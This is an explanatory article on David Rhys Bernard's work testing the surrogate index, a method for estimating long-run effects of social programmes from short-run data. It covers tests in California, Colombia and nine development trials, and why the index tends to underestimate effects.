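# David Rhys Bernard on estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data

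## How can a long-run effect be estimated before it is observed?

Many social programmes aim at outcomes that take years or decades to arrive. A government that gives cash to the parents of eight-year-olds may hope that the children will finish school and earn more as adults. Researchers can measure such effects with a randomised controlled trial (RCT), in which they randomly assign families to receive the cash or to join a control group. The average difference in outcomes between the groups, called the treatment effect, shows what the programme did. But if the trial starts when the children are eight, researchers must wait ten years to measure school completion and longer to measure adult income, and the government has to decide about the programme well before then. Researchers therefore tend to report what they can measure early. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, criticises education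 trials for reporting that test scores rose by 0.2 standard deviations (a unit of the spread in scores) when readers want to know whether the children will find better jobs and escape poverty.

The economist David Rhys Bernard has tested the surrogate index, a statistical method for estimating long-run effects before they are observed, in two papers titled *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*. Bernard (2020) tried the method on cash transfers for schooling in Colombia. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) extended the test to nine trials and found that the method tends to underestimate long-run effects. Bernard defended a doctoral thesis at the Paris School of Economics in September 2023 and worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In January 2024 he joined the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025),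 where he is now a program officer working on capacity building around global catastrophic risks.

### Surrogates in medicine

Medical researchers faced this problem first. A cancer trial that waits for deaths can take many years, so researchers measure something that changes sooner, such as tumour size, and call it a surrogate. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the practice to the wish of patients and society for faster access to treatments, and note that it also makes trials smaller and cheaper. Researchers can then estimate an operation's effect on survival by combining its effect on tumour size with the relation between tumour size and survival.

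This can go wrong even when tumour size predicts survival very well. For example, an operation might shrink tumours but also damage the heart. Patients with small tumours live longer on average, but the operation may not lengthen anyone's life.

The biostatistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what would rule such cases out. On Prentice's definition, which Weir and Taylor quote, a surrogate is valid when a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome that matters. The central requirement is that the surrogate capture all of the outcome's dependence on treatment. Take two patients with tumours of the same size, one of whom had the operation. If knowing which one had it would help to predict who lives longer, the surrogate fails. In symbols, with T for treatment, Y for the long-run outcome and S for the surrogate, the Prentice criterion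 is

T ⊥ Y | S

which reads "treatment and outcome are independent, given the surrogate". Prentice's definition concerned a yes-or-no question, whether there is any effect at all. Economists have since put the same condition to a more demanding use, estimating how large the effect is.

Bernard thinks it highly unlikely that a social programme could affect long-term outcomes only through a single surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of smaller school classes, which may raise adult earnings partly through non-cognitive skills that test scores miss. It also describes an online advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. This may work well when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product.

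### Combining many surrogates

Athey and colleagues propose using many short-run outcomes together. Each may be a poor surrogate alone, but if a programme works through mathematics, language and social skills, researchers who measure all three will miss less of its effect. It also helps to have several imperfect measures of one thing. For example, a written and an oral exam together capture more of a child's skill than either does alone.

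The method needs two datasets. Bernard and colleagues illustrate them with a cash transfer to the parents of eight-year-olds, where the outcome of interest is whether the children graduate from high school at 18. The experimental sample comes from the trial. It records who received the transfer and the children's school enrolment, test scores and height at age ten, but not whether they graduated, because that is still eight years away. The observational sample covers other, usually older, children. It contains the same measurements at age ten and also whether each child graduated, but the families in it need not have received a transfer. Both samples may include baseline covariates, which are characteristics from before the treatment, such as parents' education.

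The estimate then takes three stages. Researchers first use regression or machine learning on the observational sample to fit a model that predicts graduation from enrolment, test scores, height and the covariates. Next they use the model to predict the chance of graduating for every child in the trial. Finally they compare the average prediction in the treatment group with the average in the control group, as they would have compared real graduation rates.

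The prediction is the surrogate index. Formally it is the expected long-run outcome for someone with surrogates s and covariates x in the observational sample:

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, observational sample]

Writing ĥ for the fitted version of h, the estimated treatment effect in a trial that gives everyone the same chance of treatment is a difference between two averages:

estimated effect = (mean of ĥ among the treated) − (mean of ĥ among the controls)

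With a linear model and no covariates, the researchers can estimate the long-run effect by multiplying the programme's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's weight in the prediction, then adding up the products.

Some invented numbers show the sum. Suppose the transfer raises the share of children in school at age ten by 0.10, or ten percentage points, and raises test scores by 0.20 standard deviations. Suppose also that in the observational sample enrolment has a weight of 0.40 in predicting graduation and test scores a weight of 0.05. The index then gives

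0.40 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05

or a rise of five percentage points in the graduation rate, eight years before anyone can count the graduates. Enrolment supplies four fifths of the estimate although the effect on test scores looks larger. The weights settle how much each short-run result counts, a matter that researchers otherwise tend to leave to judgement.

### The assumptions, and how they fail

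Whether 0.05 is correct depends on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness requires that, among people with the same covariates, who gets treated is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without treatment. Random assignment ensures this, so researchers running an RCT don't need to justify the assumption further.

Surrogacy is the Prentice criterion applied to the whole set of surrogates and covariates: T ⊥ Y | S, X. In the example, once a child's enrolment, test scores and height at ten are known, knowing whether the family received the transfer must not help predict graduation.

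Comparability requires that people with the same surrogates and covariates have the same distribution of long-run outcomes in both samples. For example, a model fitted to children who were ten in an earlier decade, or who lived in another city, has to hold for the children in the trial. The observational sample must also include children similar to every child in the trial, or the model has to extrapolate. Athey and colleagues observe that writers on surrogates had relied on an assumption like this for years without stating it.

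Together the assumptions allow h(s, x) to replace the missing outcome. Surrogacy implies that treated and control children with the same surrogates and covariates have the same expected outcome, and comparability implies that this expected outcome is the same as in the observational sample.

Surrogacy can fail because part of the effect bypasses the surrogates. Suppose the transfer also improves children's social and emotional skills, which nobody measured, and that this adds 0.02 to the graduation rate. If those skills are uncorrelated with enrolment and test scores, the weights on those two surrogates reflect none of the skills' influence, and the index still gives 0.05 when the true effect is 0.07. The surrogate bias, meaning the estimate minus the true effect, is −0.02, so the method misses more than a quarter of the benefit. The bias would be smaller if children with better social skills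 also tended to stay in school, because the weight on enrolment would then include some of the influence of those skills. A weight of 0.50 instead of 0.40 would raise the estimate to 0.06. If the effect that bypassed the surrogates were harmful, the index would overestimate the benefit.

An unobserved cause of both the surrogate and the outcome also breaks the assumption, even when the programme works entirely through the surrogates. For example, ambitious parents may keep their children in school at ten and also see them through to graduation. Enrolment then predicts graduation partly because enrolled children are more likely to have ambitious parents, and a transfer that raises enrolment does not make parents more ambitious. If enrolment itself adds only 0.25 to the chance of graduating, and the weight on test scores is correct, the true effect is 0.035, so an index of 0.05 overstates it.

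This violates surrogacy even though the transfer affects graduation only through enrolment. Control children who are in school at ten got there without the money, so their parents are more ambitious on average than the parents of enrolled children in the treatment group. Treatment therefore predicts graduation among children with the same enrolment status. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) describes this mechanism and shows that it also undermines comparability. In the example, some of the trial's enrolled children are in school only because of the transfer, and the observational sample has no such children.

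Athey and colleagues work out how large the bias can be. When only surrogacy fails, the bias depends on how much treatment still changes the outcome among people with the same surrogates and covariates, so a small violation causes a small bias. When only comparability fails, the bias depends on how the prediction differs between the samples and how strongly the programme affects the surrogates, so the bias is small if the programme barely changes them.

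A harder problem is that researchers who need the method cannot test whether its assumptions hold. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions, taken together, have no testable implications in the two datasets. Checking surrogacy requires data on both treatment and the long-run outcome for the same people, but the trial lacks data on the outcome and the observational sample lacks data on treatment. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work? (2026)* repeats the point and treats effects that bypass the surrogate as common in practice. Where a trial has several rounds of follow-up, researchers can partly check the assumptions by predicting a medium-run result from earlier ones and seeing whether the prediction comes true. However, an accurate prediction at four years is only indirect evidence that predictions at twenty years will be accurate.

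### Why a prediction can be more precise than the outcome

Waiting for the real outcome removes these doubts, but the index can give a more precise estimate. Two children might have the same enrolment record and the same scores at ten, but one graduates and the other drops out after an illness in the family. Their real outcomes are recorded as 1 and 0, while the index predicts the same value for both, perhaps 0.7. The index therefore leaves out the effect of the illness, which is unrelated to the transfer and only adds noise to the comparison between groups.

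Using the index can make the estimate much more precise. If the surrogates and covariates explain a quarter of the variance in the long-run outcome, the index has half the outcome's standard deviation. With an observational sample large enough to estimate the weights precisely, the standard error of the estimated effect (its margin of sampling uncertainty) also falls by about half. The standard error reflects only sampling noise, so the estimate will still be biased if the transfer works through a path that nobody measured.

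### The California test

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a case where the long-run effect was already known. Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) was a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work, and the research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of it in six counties. Riverside, whose staff urged people to take any job they could get, was the experimental sample, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 controls. Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego supplied an observational sample of 13,725. The researchers set aside the long-run outcomes in Riverside and the treatment assignments in the observational sample, then asked how many quarters of early data they would need to recover the programme's average effect on employment over nine years (36 quarters). The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt. The effect measured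 in the trial was a rise of 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The middle column shows the estimate if an evaluator assumes that the average effect so far will last. GAIN's effect was large at first and then faded, so after six quarters that assumption gives nearly double the true figure. The index allows for fading because, in the other three counties, having a job early on only moderately predicted employment years later. With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the trial's result. It did nearly as well on earnings, estimating $239 a quarter against the trial's $249. Athey and colleagues report that the index reduces standard errors for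 employment by 35%, but the standard errors in their results, 0.6 points for the six-quarter index and 1.2 for the trial, imply a reduction of about half.

Since the full records existed, they could also test the assumptions directly. Surrogacy held up with six quarters of surrogates, when treatment predicted only a further 0.4 points of employment, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With one quarter, it predicted a further 5.2 points. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside had long-run employment about 1.1 points below that of people elsewhere with the same six-quarter records and background, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The estimate may have held up despite this because a gap of equal size for everyone cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. The test does not show whether the gap was constant or varied with the surrogates,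 in which case it would not cancel.

The estimate still depended heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and 12.4 points. Without comparability, the range is −7.6 to 19.4 points.

GAIN was also a favourable case. The outcome was average employment over nine years, and the surrogates included employment in the first six of those 36 quarters, so they already contained part of the outcome. An evaluator in Riverside could not have known at the time that six quarters would be enough and three would not. Athey and colleagues accept that surrogacy is open to question in any single application, and propose that researchers build a library of indices recording which short-run measures have matched which long-run results in past trials. Bernard's papers add harder cases, from programmes in poor and middle-income countries where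 the early measures often differ in kind from the outcome being predicted.

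## How did Bernard and his coauthors test the method?

Bernard and his coauthors tested the surrogate index much as Athey and colleagues did in California. They took trials with known long-run results, predicted those results from the early data, and compared the two. The approach goes back to LaLonde's 1986 paper, *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*. LaLonde took a randomised field experiment on an employment and training programme and worked out what an economist would have concluded from it using the standard evaluation methods of the time. Many of those methods failed to reproduce the experimental result.

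Random assignment makes the trial's own long-run result an unbiased benchmark, but that result contains sampling error, so even a perfect method would not match it exactly.

### Cash transfers in Bogotá

For the 2020 paper, Bernard used two trials of conditional cash transfers, which pay families if their children attend school. Barrera-Osorio, Linden and Saavedra had studied the transfers in San Cristobal and Suba, two of the poorest localities in Bogotá.

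The San Cristobal trial covered 10,947 students entering grades 6 to 11 and compared two kinds of transfer with a control group. The "basic" transfer paid $30 every two months for ten months of the year, or $150 a year. The "savings" transfer paid $20 every two months and held back the other $50 until the student enrolled for the next year, when families have to buy uniforms and supplies. The Suba trial covered 2,544 students entering grades 9 to 11 and had its own control group. Its "incentive" transfer paid $20 every two months plus $300 for finishing secondary school and going on to tertiary education, such as university or a vocational course. Students who did not go on had to wait another year for the $300.

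The long-run outcomes date from 2016, twelve years after the programmes began. They record whether each student had enrolled in tertiary education, enrolled on time, and graduated. Barrera-Osorio and colleagues found effects close to zero for the basic and savings transfers. The incentive transfer had larger, positive effects, but only the effect on enrolling on time was statistically significant.

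Bernard had 11 possible surrogates. Three recorded school enrolment in 2006, 2007 and 2008, and another three recorded whether students were on time, repeating a grade or dropping out in those years. One showed whether they sat the secondary school exit exam. The last four described any tertiary enrolment by 2012. Bernard also had 17 baseline covariates, including household wealth, income and education. He dropped the roughly 10% of students with missing data.

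The full data include both treatment and long-run outcomes, so Bernard could first check whether the transfers still predicted the outcomes after controlling for the surrogates and covariates. The remaining effect did not differ significantly from zero in any of the nine combinations of treatment and outcome. However, it never differed significantly from the total effect either, because most of the total effects were so small. The incentive transfer gives more useful evidence, since its total effects were larger and almost nothing remained after the adjustment. Even this check could mislead if an unmeasured characteristic influenced both the surrogates and the outcomes.

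### Three ways to build the observational sample

The main test also needed an observational sample, and Bernard built one in three ways.

In the easiest test for the method, Bernard split a trial in half at random. He deleted the treatment records from one half, which became the observational sample, and the long-run outcomes from the other, which became the experimental sample. Any single split might give an unusual answer by chance, so he repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the estimates. Both halves come from the same population and contain the same mix of treated and untreated students, so on average comparability holds and only surrogacy is in doubt.

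In another design, Bernard used the San Cristobal students who received the savings transfer as the observational sample and predicted the effect of the basic transfer, then swapped the two. This is a harder test because a transfer might change how a surrogate relates to the long-term outcome. For example, a student who stays in school only because of the money may be less likely to go to university than one who would have stayed anyway. A model fitted to students who all received one transfer could then predict wrongly for students who received the other transfer or none.

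The most realistic design used one trial to predict the results of the other. Bernard fitted the model in Suba and predicted effects in San Cristobal, then did the reverse. He kept only the San Cristobal students who had started in grades 9 to 11 so that the ages matched. The design is realistic because an evaluator would normally have to borrow data from a different population, although two poor neighbourhoods of one city are probably more alike than most populations an evaluator would have to compare.

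With all the surrogates, the estimates did not differ significantly from the trial results in any of the three designs, and most were close to them. When Bernard predicted across neighbourhoods, the estimates were a little low for the basic and incentive transfers and a little high for the savings transfer.

In a talk about the work, Bernard also showed results from the surrogate score, a second method that Athey and colleagues had proposed. Researchers first use the trial to estimate how likely someone with given surrogates and covariates is to have been treated. They then take two weighted averages of the real long-run outcomes in the observational sample, one giving more weight to people who resemble the treatment group and the other to people who resemble the controls. The difference between the averages is the estimated effect. When the method was used to predict across neighbourhoods,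 its estimates also fell within the trials' 95% confidence intervals.

### Which surrogates did the work?

Bernard then repeated the cross-neighbourhood test with fewer surrogates, keeping all the baseline covariates. With only school enrolment in 2006–2008, the predicted effects were almost exactly zero, while the trial effects ranged from one to four percentage points. Adding the records of repetition and dropout made no visible difference. Adding the exit exam moved some estimates slightly closer to the trial results. When Bernard used the four variables on tertiary enrolment by 2012 as the only surrogates, the estimates came much closer.

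Bernard's explanation is that secondary enrolment hardly predicted tertiary education almost ten years later. This may be partly because the students in this test were in the last three grades of school at the start, so many would have been due to leave by 2008 whether or not they were heading for university.

The success of the 2012 variables is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who had enrolled in tertiary education by 2012 automatically counts as having enrolled by 2016. The surrogate therefore determines much of that outcome. Enrollment by 2012 also strongly predicts graduation, since a degree in Colombia typically takes four or five years.

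Bernard concluded that the method worked well over four to five years and poorly over about ten. But the two forecasts also used different surrogates. The shorter one used tertiary enrolment to predict tertiary education, while the longer one had only school records. The results therefore can't show whether ten years is too long in itself or whether the method would have worked with better early measures.

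The discussant at Bernard's talk also objected that two of the three treatments had effects close to zero, so matching them was "not a very high bar to clear". If a programme changes neither the surrogates nor the outcome, almost any method will correctly predict no effect. This is a serious objection, because only one of the nine effects in the original results was statistically distinguishable from zero. Guessing zero every time would have been within the margin of error for the other eight. The test with fewer surrogates partly answers the objection, because its estimates moved towards the trial results when Bernard used the right variables. But the effects were only a few percentage points, and judging closeness by eye is a weaker test than correctly predicting a large effect.

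Bernard agreed that the surrogate index would almost mechanically predict no long-run effect for programmes with no intermediate effect, but saw no theoretical reason to expect it to err towards zero when there was one. Bernard wanted trials with many rounds of follow-up, but few were available. Development economists had only begun running randomised trials in large numbers about twenty years earlier, and many were keeping their long-run data private until they had published their results.

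### Nine trials

By 2023 more data had become available. Bernard and colleagues chose nine long-running trials with large enough samples. The trials tested 16 treatments and measured final outcomes 5 to 20 years after treatment.

| Programme | Country | Years | Survey waves after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cash transfers | Colombia | 12 | 5 |
| School uniforms and HIV education | Kenya | 7 | 3 |
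| Cash grants to small businesses | Sri Lanka | 5 | 12 |
| Cash grants to young people | Uganda | 9 | 3 |
| Assets and training for very poor households | India | 7 | 3 |
| Psychotherapy for depressed mothers | Pakistan | 7 | 3 |
| Conditional cash transfers | Mexico | 6 | 7 |
| Empowerment and incentives to delay marriage | Bangladesh | 10 | 3 |
| Deworming of schoolchildren | Kenya | 20 | 4 |

The paper is inconsistent on two of these entries. Its appendix describes the Indian study as a ten-year follow-up and lists measurements from year eight among the surrogates, so the final outcome probably dates from year ten. For Bangladesh, the appendix gives two waves instead of three.

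This range largely answers the discussant's objection. Some of the effects are large, such as the Indian programme's 0.6 standard deviation increase in household consumption. The effects also change differently over time. In India they grew for seven years and then persisted. In Uganda the grants had significant effects after two and four years, but most had faded to zero by year nine as the control group caught up. The therapy in Pakistan reduced depression by 39 percentage points after one year and by five after seven. Bernard had named deworming as a case where the method would probably fail, because its effects seemed large at first, absent in the medium term and large again later.

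The sample is still not typical of development programmes. Researchers are more likely to pay for a long follow-up when the early results are good and seem likely to last, and Bernard and colleagues note that such effects may also be easier to predict. But nobody designed these trials for the surrogate index. A team that planned to use it could measure more of the ways its programme might work, and might get better predictions.

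### Predicting one wave from earlier ones

In each trial, Bernard and colleagues first estimated the real effect by comparing everyone assigned to the programme with everyone in the control group, whether or not they took up the offer. This matters in India, where only 266 of the 514 households assigned to the programme accepted it. They then hid the long-run outcome, predicted it and estimated the effect again. To put the results on one scale, they divided each estimate by the standard deviation of the real outcome in the control group.

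They also used every feasible combination of waves. In a trial with five waves, the first wave can predict the second, the first or the first two together can predict the third, and so on. For an outcome recorded in every wave, this gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 tests. The twelve waves in Sri Lanka allow up to 66. Many of these tests share the same outcome but leave different gaps between it and the last surrogate, so they could study the effect of the gap's length more directly than the Colombian data allowed.

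They used the trial's own control group as the observational sample, and they call this the same-sample design. They fitted the model to the control group's data, including long-run outcomes, and used it to predict outcomes for both the control and treatment groups. This is always possible because every trial has a control group. It also makes comparability far easier to satisfy than it would be in practice, because the two samples share a place, a period and a set of survey questions. Bernard's earlier test across two neighbourhoods was harder in this respect, although it covered only one city.

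Using the controls in both stages risks overfitting, because the model may pick up chance patterns among these particular people that hold for nobody else. The risk is greatest in a small trial with many variables, such as the one in Sri Lanka, which had 408 businesses and up to eleven earlier waves of surrogates. The overlap also makes it too easy to predict the controls' average. An ordinary regression reproduces the average of the data used to fit it, so the predicted average for the controls equals their real average, and any error in the estimated effect comes from the treatment group.

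As a check, Bernard and his coauthors used a cross-arm design in the four trials with more than one treatment: Colombia, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and the Kenyan trial of uniforms and HIV education. They fitted the model to one treatment group, which served as the observational sample, and predicted outcomes for the remaining groups, including the controls, so nobody appeared in both samples. But everyone in the observational sample had received a treatment that nobody in the other sample had, so comparability can fail if that treatment changed how the surrogates relate to the outcome.

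### Five ways to make the prediction

Bernard and colleagues compared five methods of fitting the model, each with and without baseline covariates:

- a regression on the one surrogate most strongly correlated with the long-run outcome
- a "kitchen sink" regression on all the surrogates
- lasso, a regression that limits the total size of the coefficients and so sets those of weak predictors to zero
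- XGBoost, a machine-learning method that builds a series of decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it
- M-lasso, or "mediation lasso", which the authors designed for this problem

An ordinary lasso selects variables by how well they predict the outcome, which may not be enough for estimating a treatment effect. In the earlier invented example of a cash transfer, test scores had a weight of only 0.05 in predicting graduation, so a lasso might drop them. If test scores were unrelated to enrolment, the estimated effect would then fall from 0.05 to 0.04, because the model would leave out the transfer's effect through test scores.

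M-lasso gives such a variable a second chance. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run a lasso of the long-run outcome on the surrogates in the observational sample.
2. Run a lasso of treatment on the surrogates in the experimental sample, to find those that differ between treated and control participants.
3. Keep every surrogate that either lasso selected.
4. Select covariates in a similar way, keeping any that predict the long-run outcome, the treatment or one of the surrogates from step 3.
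5. Fit an ordinary regression of the long-run outcome on everything kept, and use it as the surrogate index.

The version without covariates skips step 4. In the example, step 2 could keep test scores that would otherwise be dropped, because children whose families received the transfer score higher. The ordinary regression in step 5 matters because a lasso removes some coefficients and shrinks the rest. Choosing covariates that predict the surrogates is meant to include common causes of surrogate and outcome, such as parental ambition. Because treatment was randomly assigned, covariates should not predict it unless the chance of treatment differed between groups of participants.

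An evaluator could follow all these steps without knowing the trial's long-run outcome. But M-lasso cannot capture an unmeasured pathway, and even if treatment changes a surrogate, that surrogate may not affect the outcome. The procedure adapts a 2014 technique by Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen for choosing control variables. Bernard had used that technique in Colombia, and in a footnote to the 2020 paper he suggested selecting surrogates and covariates separately.

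Both lasso methods can also select no surrogates, and then they produce no estimate. Bernard and colleagues regard this as realistic, because practitioners would be unlikely to rely on surrogates that don't predict their outcome. To compare the methods fairly, they kept only the 743 combinations of outcome, surrogates and treatment for which every method gave an estimate. The comparison therefore leaves out some of the least promising cases, perhaps including ones like the school enrolment records in Bogotá.

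### Combining the results

Those 743 combinations are far from being 743 independent tests. They come from nine trials, and many reuse the same people and the same outcome. The authors therefore combine them in a random-effects meta-analysis, which averages the results while allowing the true bias to differ from case to case. For result i in trial j, the model is

θ̂ᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + vᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where θ̂ᵢⱼ is the surrogate estimate minus the trial's own estimate. The average bias across all trials is μ, and a negative value means that the method tends to give estimates below the trial results. The term uⱼ is the amount by which the average bias in one trial differs from μ, vᵢⱼ is the further variation between results within that trial, and εᵢⱼ is sampling error. More precise estimates receive more weight, and the standard errors allow for correlation between results from the same trial.

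Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the authors also report how much the bias varies. They rank the methods by root mean squared error, which combines the average bias with that variation.

Neither paper seems to have been published in a journal. The Global Priorities Institute lists Bernard's first paper as Working Paper No. 11-2020 and his later paper with colleagues as No. 13-2023. The first won the paper prize of the 2019 Early Career Conference Programme. Bernard's thesis, *Using experiments to evaluate non-experimental methods*, probably included some of this work. The Paris School of Economics names Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel among its examiners, and each had co-written the long-run study of one of the nine trials. They would have known the data well, but a thesis defence is not the same as anonymous review by a journal.

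## How close did the predictions come, and why did they fall short?

All ten versions of the surrogate index underestimated the trial effects on average. Over the 743 comparisons, Bernard and colleagues found mean biases between −0.049 and −0.069 standard deviations. The average effect in the trials was 0.105, so the method recovered about half of it.

| Method | Mean bias, no covariates | Root mean squared error, no covariates | Mean bias, with covariates | Root mean squared error, with covariates |
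|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single surrogate | −0.059 | 0.110 | −0.069 | 0.134 |
| All surrogates | −0.049 | 0.105 | −0.064 | 0.131 |
| Lasso | −0.051 | 0.104 | −0.054 | 0.101 |
| M-lasso | −0.050 | 0.102 | −0.064 | 0.127 |
| XGBoost | −0.057 | 0.115 | −0.060 | 0.113 |

The authors use M-lasso without covariates for the rest of their analysis. Its mean bias was −0.050, and the standard deviation of its biases was 0.089. Together these give a root mean squared error of 0.102, nearly as large as the average effect.

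The choice of method made little difference. Without covariates, even the single best surrogate did almost as well as M-lasso. This may be because an early measurement of the outcome itself contains much of the useful information. In Uganda, for example, M-lasso selected income after four years to predict income after nine. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that workshop experts on experiments at 15 online platforms also found the short-run version of an outcome hard to improve on. However, those experts mostly asked whether short-run and long-run results would lead to the same decision, which is an easier test than predicting the size of an effect.

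The size of the average bias is uncertain. M-lasso's average bias is two standard errors from zero, which the authors count as statistically significant. But with only nine trials, a common small-sample correction would require about 2.3 standard errors. The ten negative averages all come from the same trials, so they aren't independent confirmations.

### Paths that nobody measured

Bernard and colleagues suggest that the trials did not measure all the ways in which the programmes worked. This explains an underestimate only if the unmeasured mechanisms affected long-term outcomes in the same direction as the measured ones.

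Athey and colleagues derive a formula for the error when surrogacy fails but comparability holds:

true effect − surrogate estimate = average of (remaining effect × a positive weight)

The remaining effect is what treatment still adds among people with the same surrogates and covariates. If it is a benefit for everyone, the index underestimates the long-term effect. In the Californian test, the index with a single quarter of data fell short by almost exactly this amount. Bernard and colleagues had the data to measure the remaining effect in their nine trials but do not report doing so, which leaves their explanation plausible but largely untested.

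Poor measurement can have the same effect as a missing path. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, consider a programme that works entirely through something researchers cannot observe directly, such as a child's skill. They have k test scores, each equal to the skill plus independent random error. If the skill has variance σ²ₛ and each error has variance σ²ₑ, a regression on the scores gives

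estimated effect = true effect × kσ²ₛ / (kσ²ₛ + σ²ₑ)

If the two variances are equal, one test recovers half of the true effect, two recover two thirds, and nine recover 90%. The estimate is always too close to zero, and the shortfall is proportional to the true effect. Household surveys often measure income and spending with considerable error, which could explain some of the bias in the nine trials.

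### Does the bias grow with the effect?

Bernard and colleagues plotted the surrogate estimates against the trial results. If the two agreed on average, the line of best fit would have a slope of 1. The average slope across the nine trials was only 0.3, which suggests that a programme with a true effect of 0.30 would get an estimate of about 0.09.

The authors recognise that noise in the trial results could also flatten this line. To rule that out, they plotted the bias against the trial results and found a steep downward slope. They argue that noise would have made this second line flatter too. But the second plot contains the same information as the first, because the bias is the surrogate estimate minus the trial result. Writing Ŝ for the surrogate estimate and R̂ for the trial result,

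slope of (Ŝ − R̂) on R̂ = (slope of Ŝ on R̂) − 1

A slope of 0.3 in the first plot therefore becomes −0.7 in the second, whatever the cause. The slopes would be the same if the index were perfect but sampling error unrelated to it made up 70% of the variance in the trial results. The index would then seem to underestimate the effect when chance made a trial result too high, and to overestimate it when chance made the result too low.

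The average bias of −0.050 does not depend on either plot, because sampling errors in the trial results tend to cancel out in an average. But since most of the effects were positive, the average would be negative whether the method subtracted a fixed amount from every effect or halved them all, so the average alone is not enough to tell which it did.

### Predictions pulled towards the average

Bernard and colleagues also argue that the index could underestimate effects even if researchers measured every surrogate, because the model pulls its predictions towards the average outcome. They took the least biased case from each trial and plotted people's predicted outcomes against their real ones. The slopes ranged from 0.025 to 0.283 and averaged 0.115, which they interpret to mean that the predictions were about 12% of what an unbiased model would have given.

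However, even the best possible prediction would have a slope below 1 in this plot. Let m be the true expected outcome for someone with given surrogates. The part of the real outcome Y that the surrogates cannot explain is uncorrelated with m, so the covariance of m and Y equals the variance of m. This gives

slope of m on Y = Cov(m, Y) / Var(Y) = Var(m) / Var(Y) = R²

where R² is the share of the variance in outcomes that the surrogates explain. A slope of 0.115 is exactly what a correct model would produce if the surrogates explained 11.5% of the variance.

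An invented example shows that such a model can still get the treatment effect right. Suppose children enrolled at age ten have a 60% chance of graduating from high school and other children have a 40% chance, entirely because of enrolment. The model predicts 0.6 or 0.4 for each child, but every real outcome is 0 or 1, so its predictions for individuals are very poor. If half the control children are enrolled, R² is only 0.04. Suppose a cash transfer then raises enrolment from 50% to 70%. The average prediction and the real graduation rate both rise from 0.50 to 0.54, so the estimated effect is correct.

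Pulling predictions towards the average does shrink the estimated effect under other conditions. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) study predictions of household wealth from satellite images in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*. They show that if a prediction equals k times the real outcome, plus a constant and an error unrelated to treatment, the estimated effect is k times the true effect. That condition fails in the enrolment example, where k would be 0.04 but the model recovers the whole effect. The condition also fits the nine trials badly. With k at 0.115, the index would have recovered about 12% of the average effect, but it recovered about half.

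The results on predictive accuracy also count against this explanation. The correlation between predicted and real outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92 and averaged about 0.45. Less accurate models pull their predictions further towards the average, so if that pull caused the bias, those models should have underestimated the effects more. But Bernard and colleagues found no clear relation between accuracy and bias.

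Reich (2026), in *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis*, explains why a model that predicts outcomes accurately can still estimate treatment effects badly. A model might predict household spending very well from where people live. But a cash transfer does not move anyone to a richer neighbourhood, so the model would estimate no effect even if spending rose. The estimate depends on how much the prediction changes when treatment changes the outcome, so a high R² is not evidence that a surrogate index will work.

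Unmeasured paths and noisy surrogates are the better explanations for the underestimate. The lasso's shrinking of coefficients can't be the main cause, because the ordinary regression on all surrogates doesn't shrink them and had almost the same bias. Bernard and colleagues also point out that the average prediction for treated people was too low, but this only restates the underestimate, because in their main design the average prediction for the controls matches the real average by construction.

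### Why leaving out covariates helped

Adding baseline covariates made the average bias more negative for all five methods. For M-lasso it went from −0.050 to −0.064. This is surprising because controlling for common causes of the surrogates and the outcome should bring the surrogacy assumption closer to holding.

Bernard and colleagues explain this using household wealth in the Colombian trial. Children from richer families are more likely both to attend high school and to go to university, so a model that leaves out wealth gives enrolment too much weight, as in the earlier example of ambitious parents. This extra weight partly offsets the underestimate from unmeasured paths.

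The authors advise against deliberately leaving out covariates, because the two errors may not be similar in size in another study. If the surrogates captured most of the programme's effect but family wealth strongly influenced both schooling and university entry, leaving out wealth could turn a small underestimate into an overestimate. The result also suggests that unmeasured paths are a larger problem than the average bias of −0.050 indicates.

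### Where were the errors larger?

Bernard and colleagues estimate that each extra year between the last surrogate and the outcome adds 0.009 to the absolute bias, which is the size of the error regardless of sign. When they compare only predictions of the same treatment's effect on the same outcome, the figure is 0.006. Neither estimate is statistically significant, but over ten years they would add 0.06 to 0.09, about as much as the average absolute bias of 0.081. The data are therefore compatible with both no decline in accuracy and a serious decline.

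The authors also compared simple programmes, which have one component that is the same for everyone (such as cash grants or deworming pills), with complex ones, such as psychotherapy. Bernard had predicted in the earlier talk that simple programmes would be easier to predict, and their average absolute bias was lower, at 0.059 compared with 0.107 for complex ones. But with only 16 treatments the difference is not significant, and it disappears when the authors compare treatments within the same trial, so it may reflect other differences between the trials.

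The choice of trials could distort all these results. If researchers mostly followed up programmes whose effects were easy to predict, the method would do worse on typical programmes.

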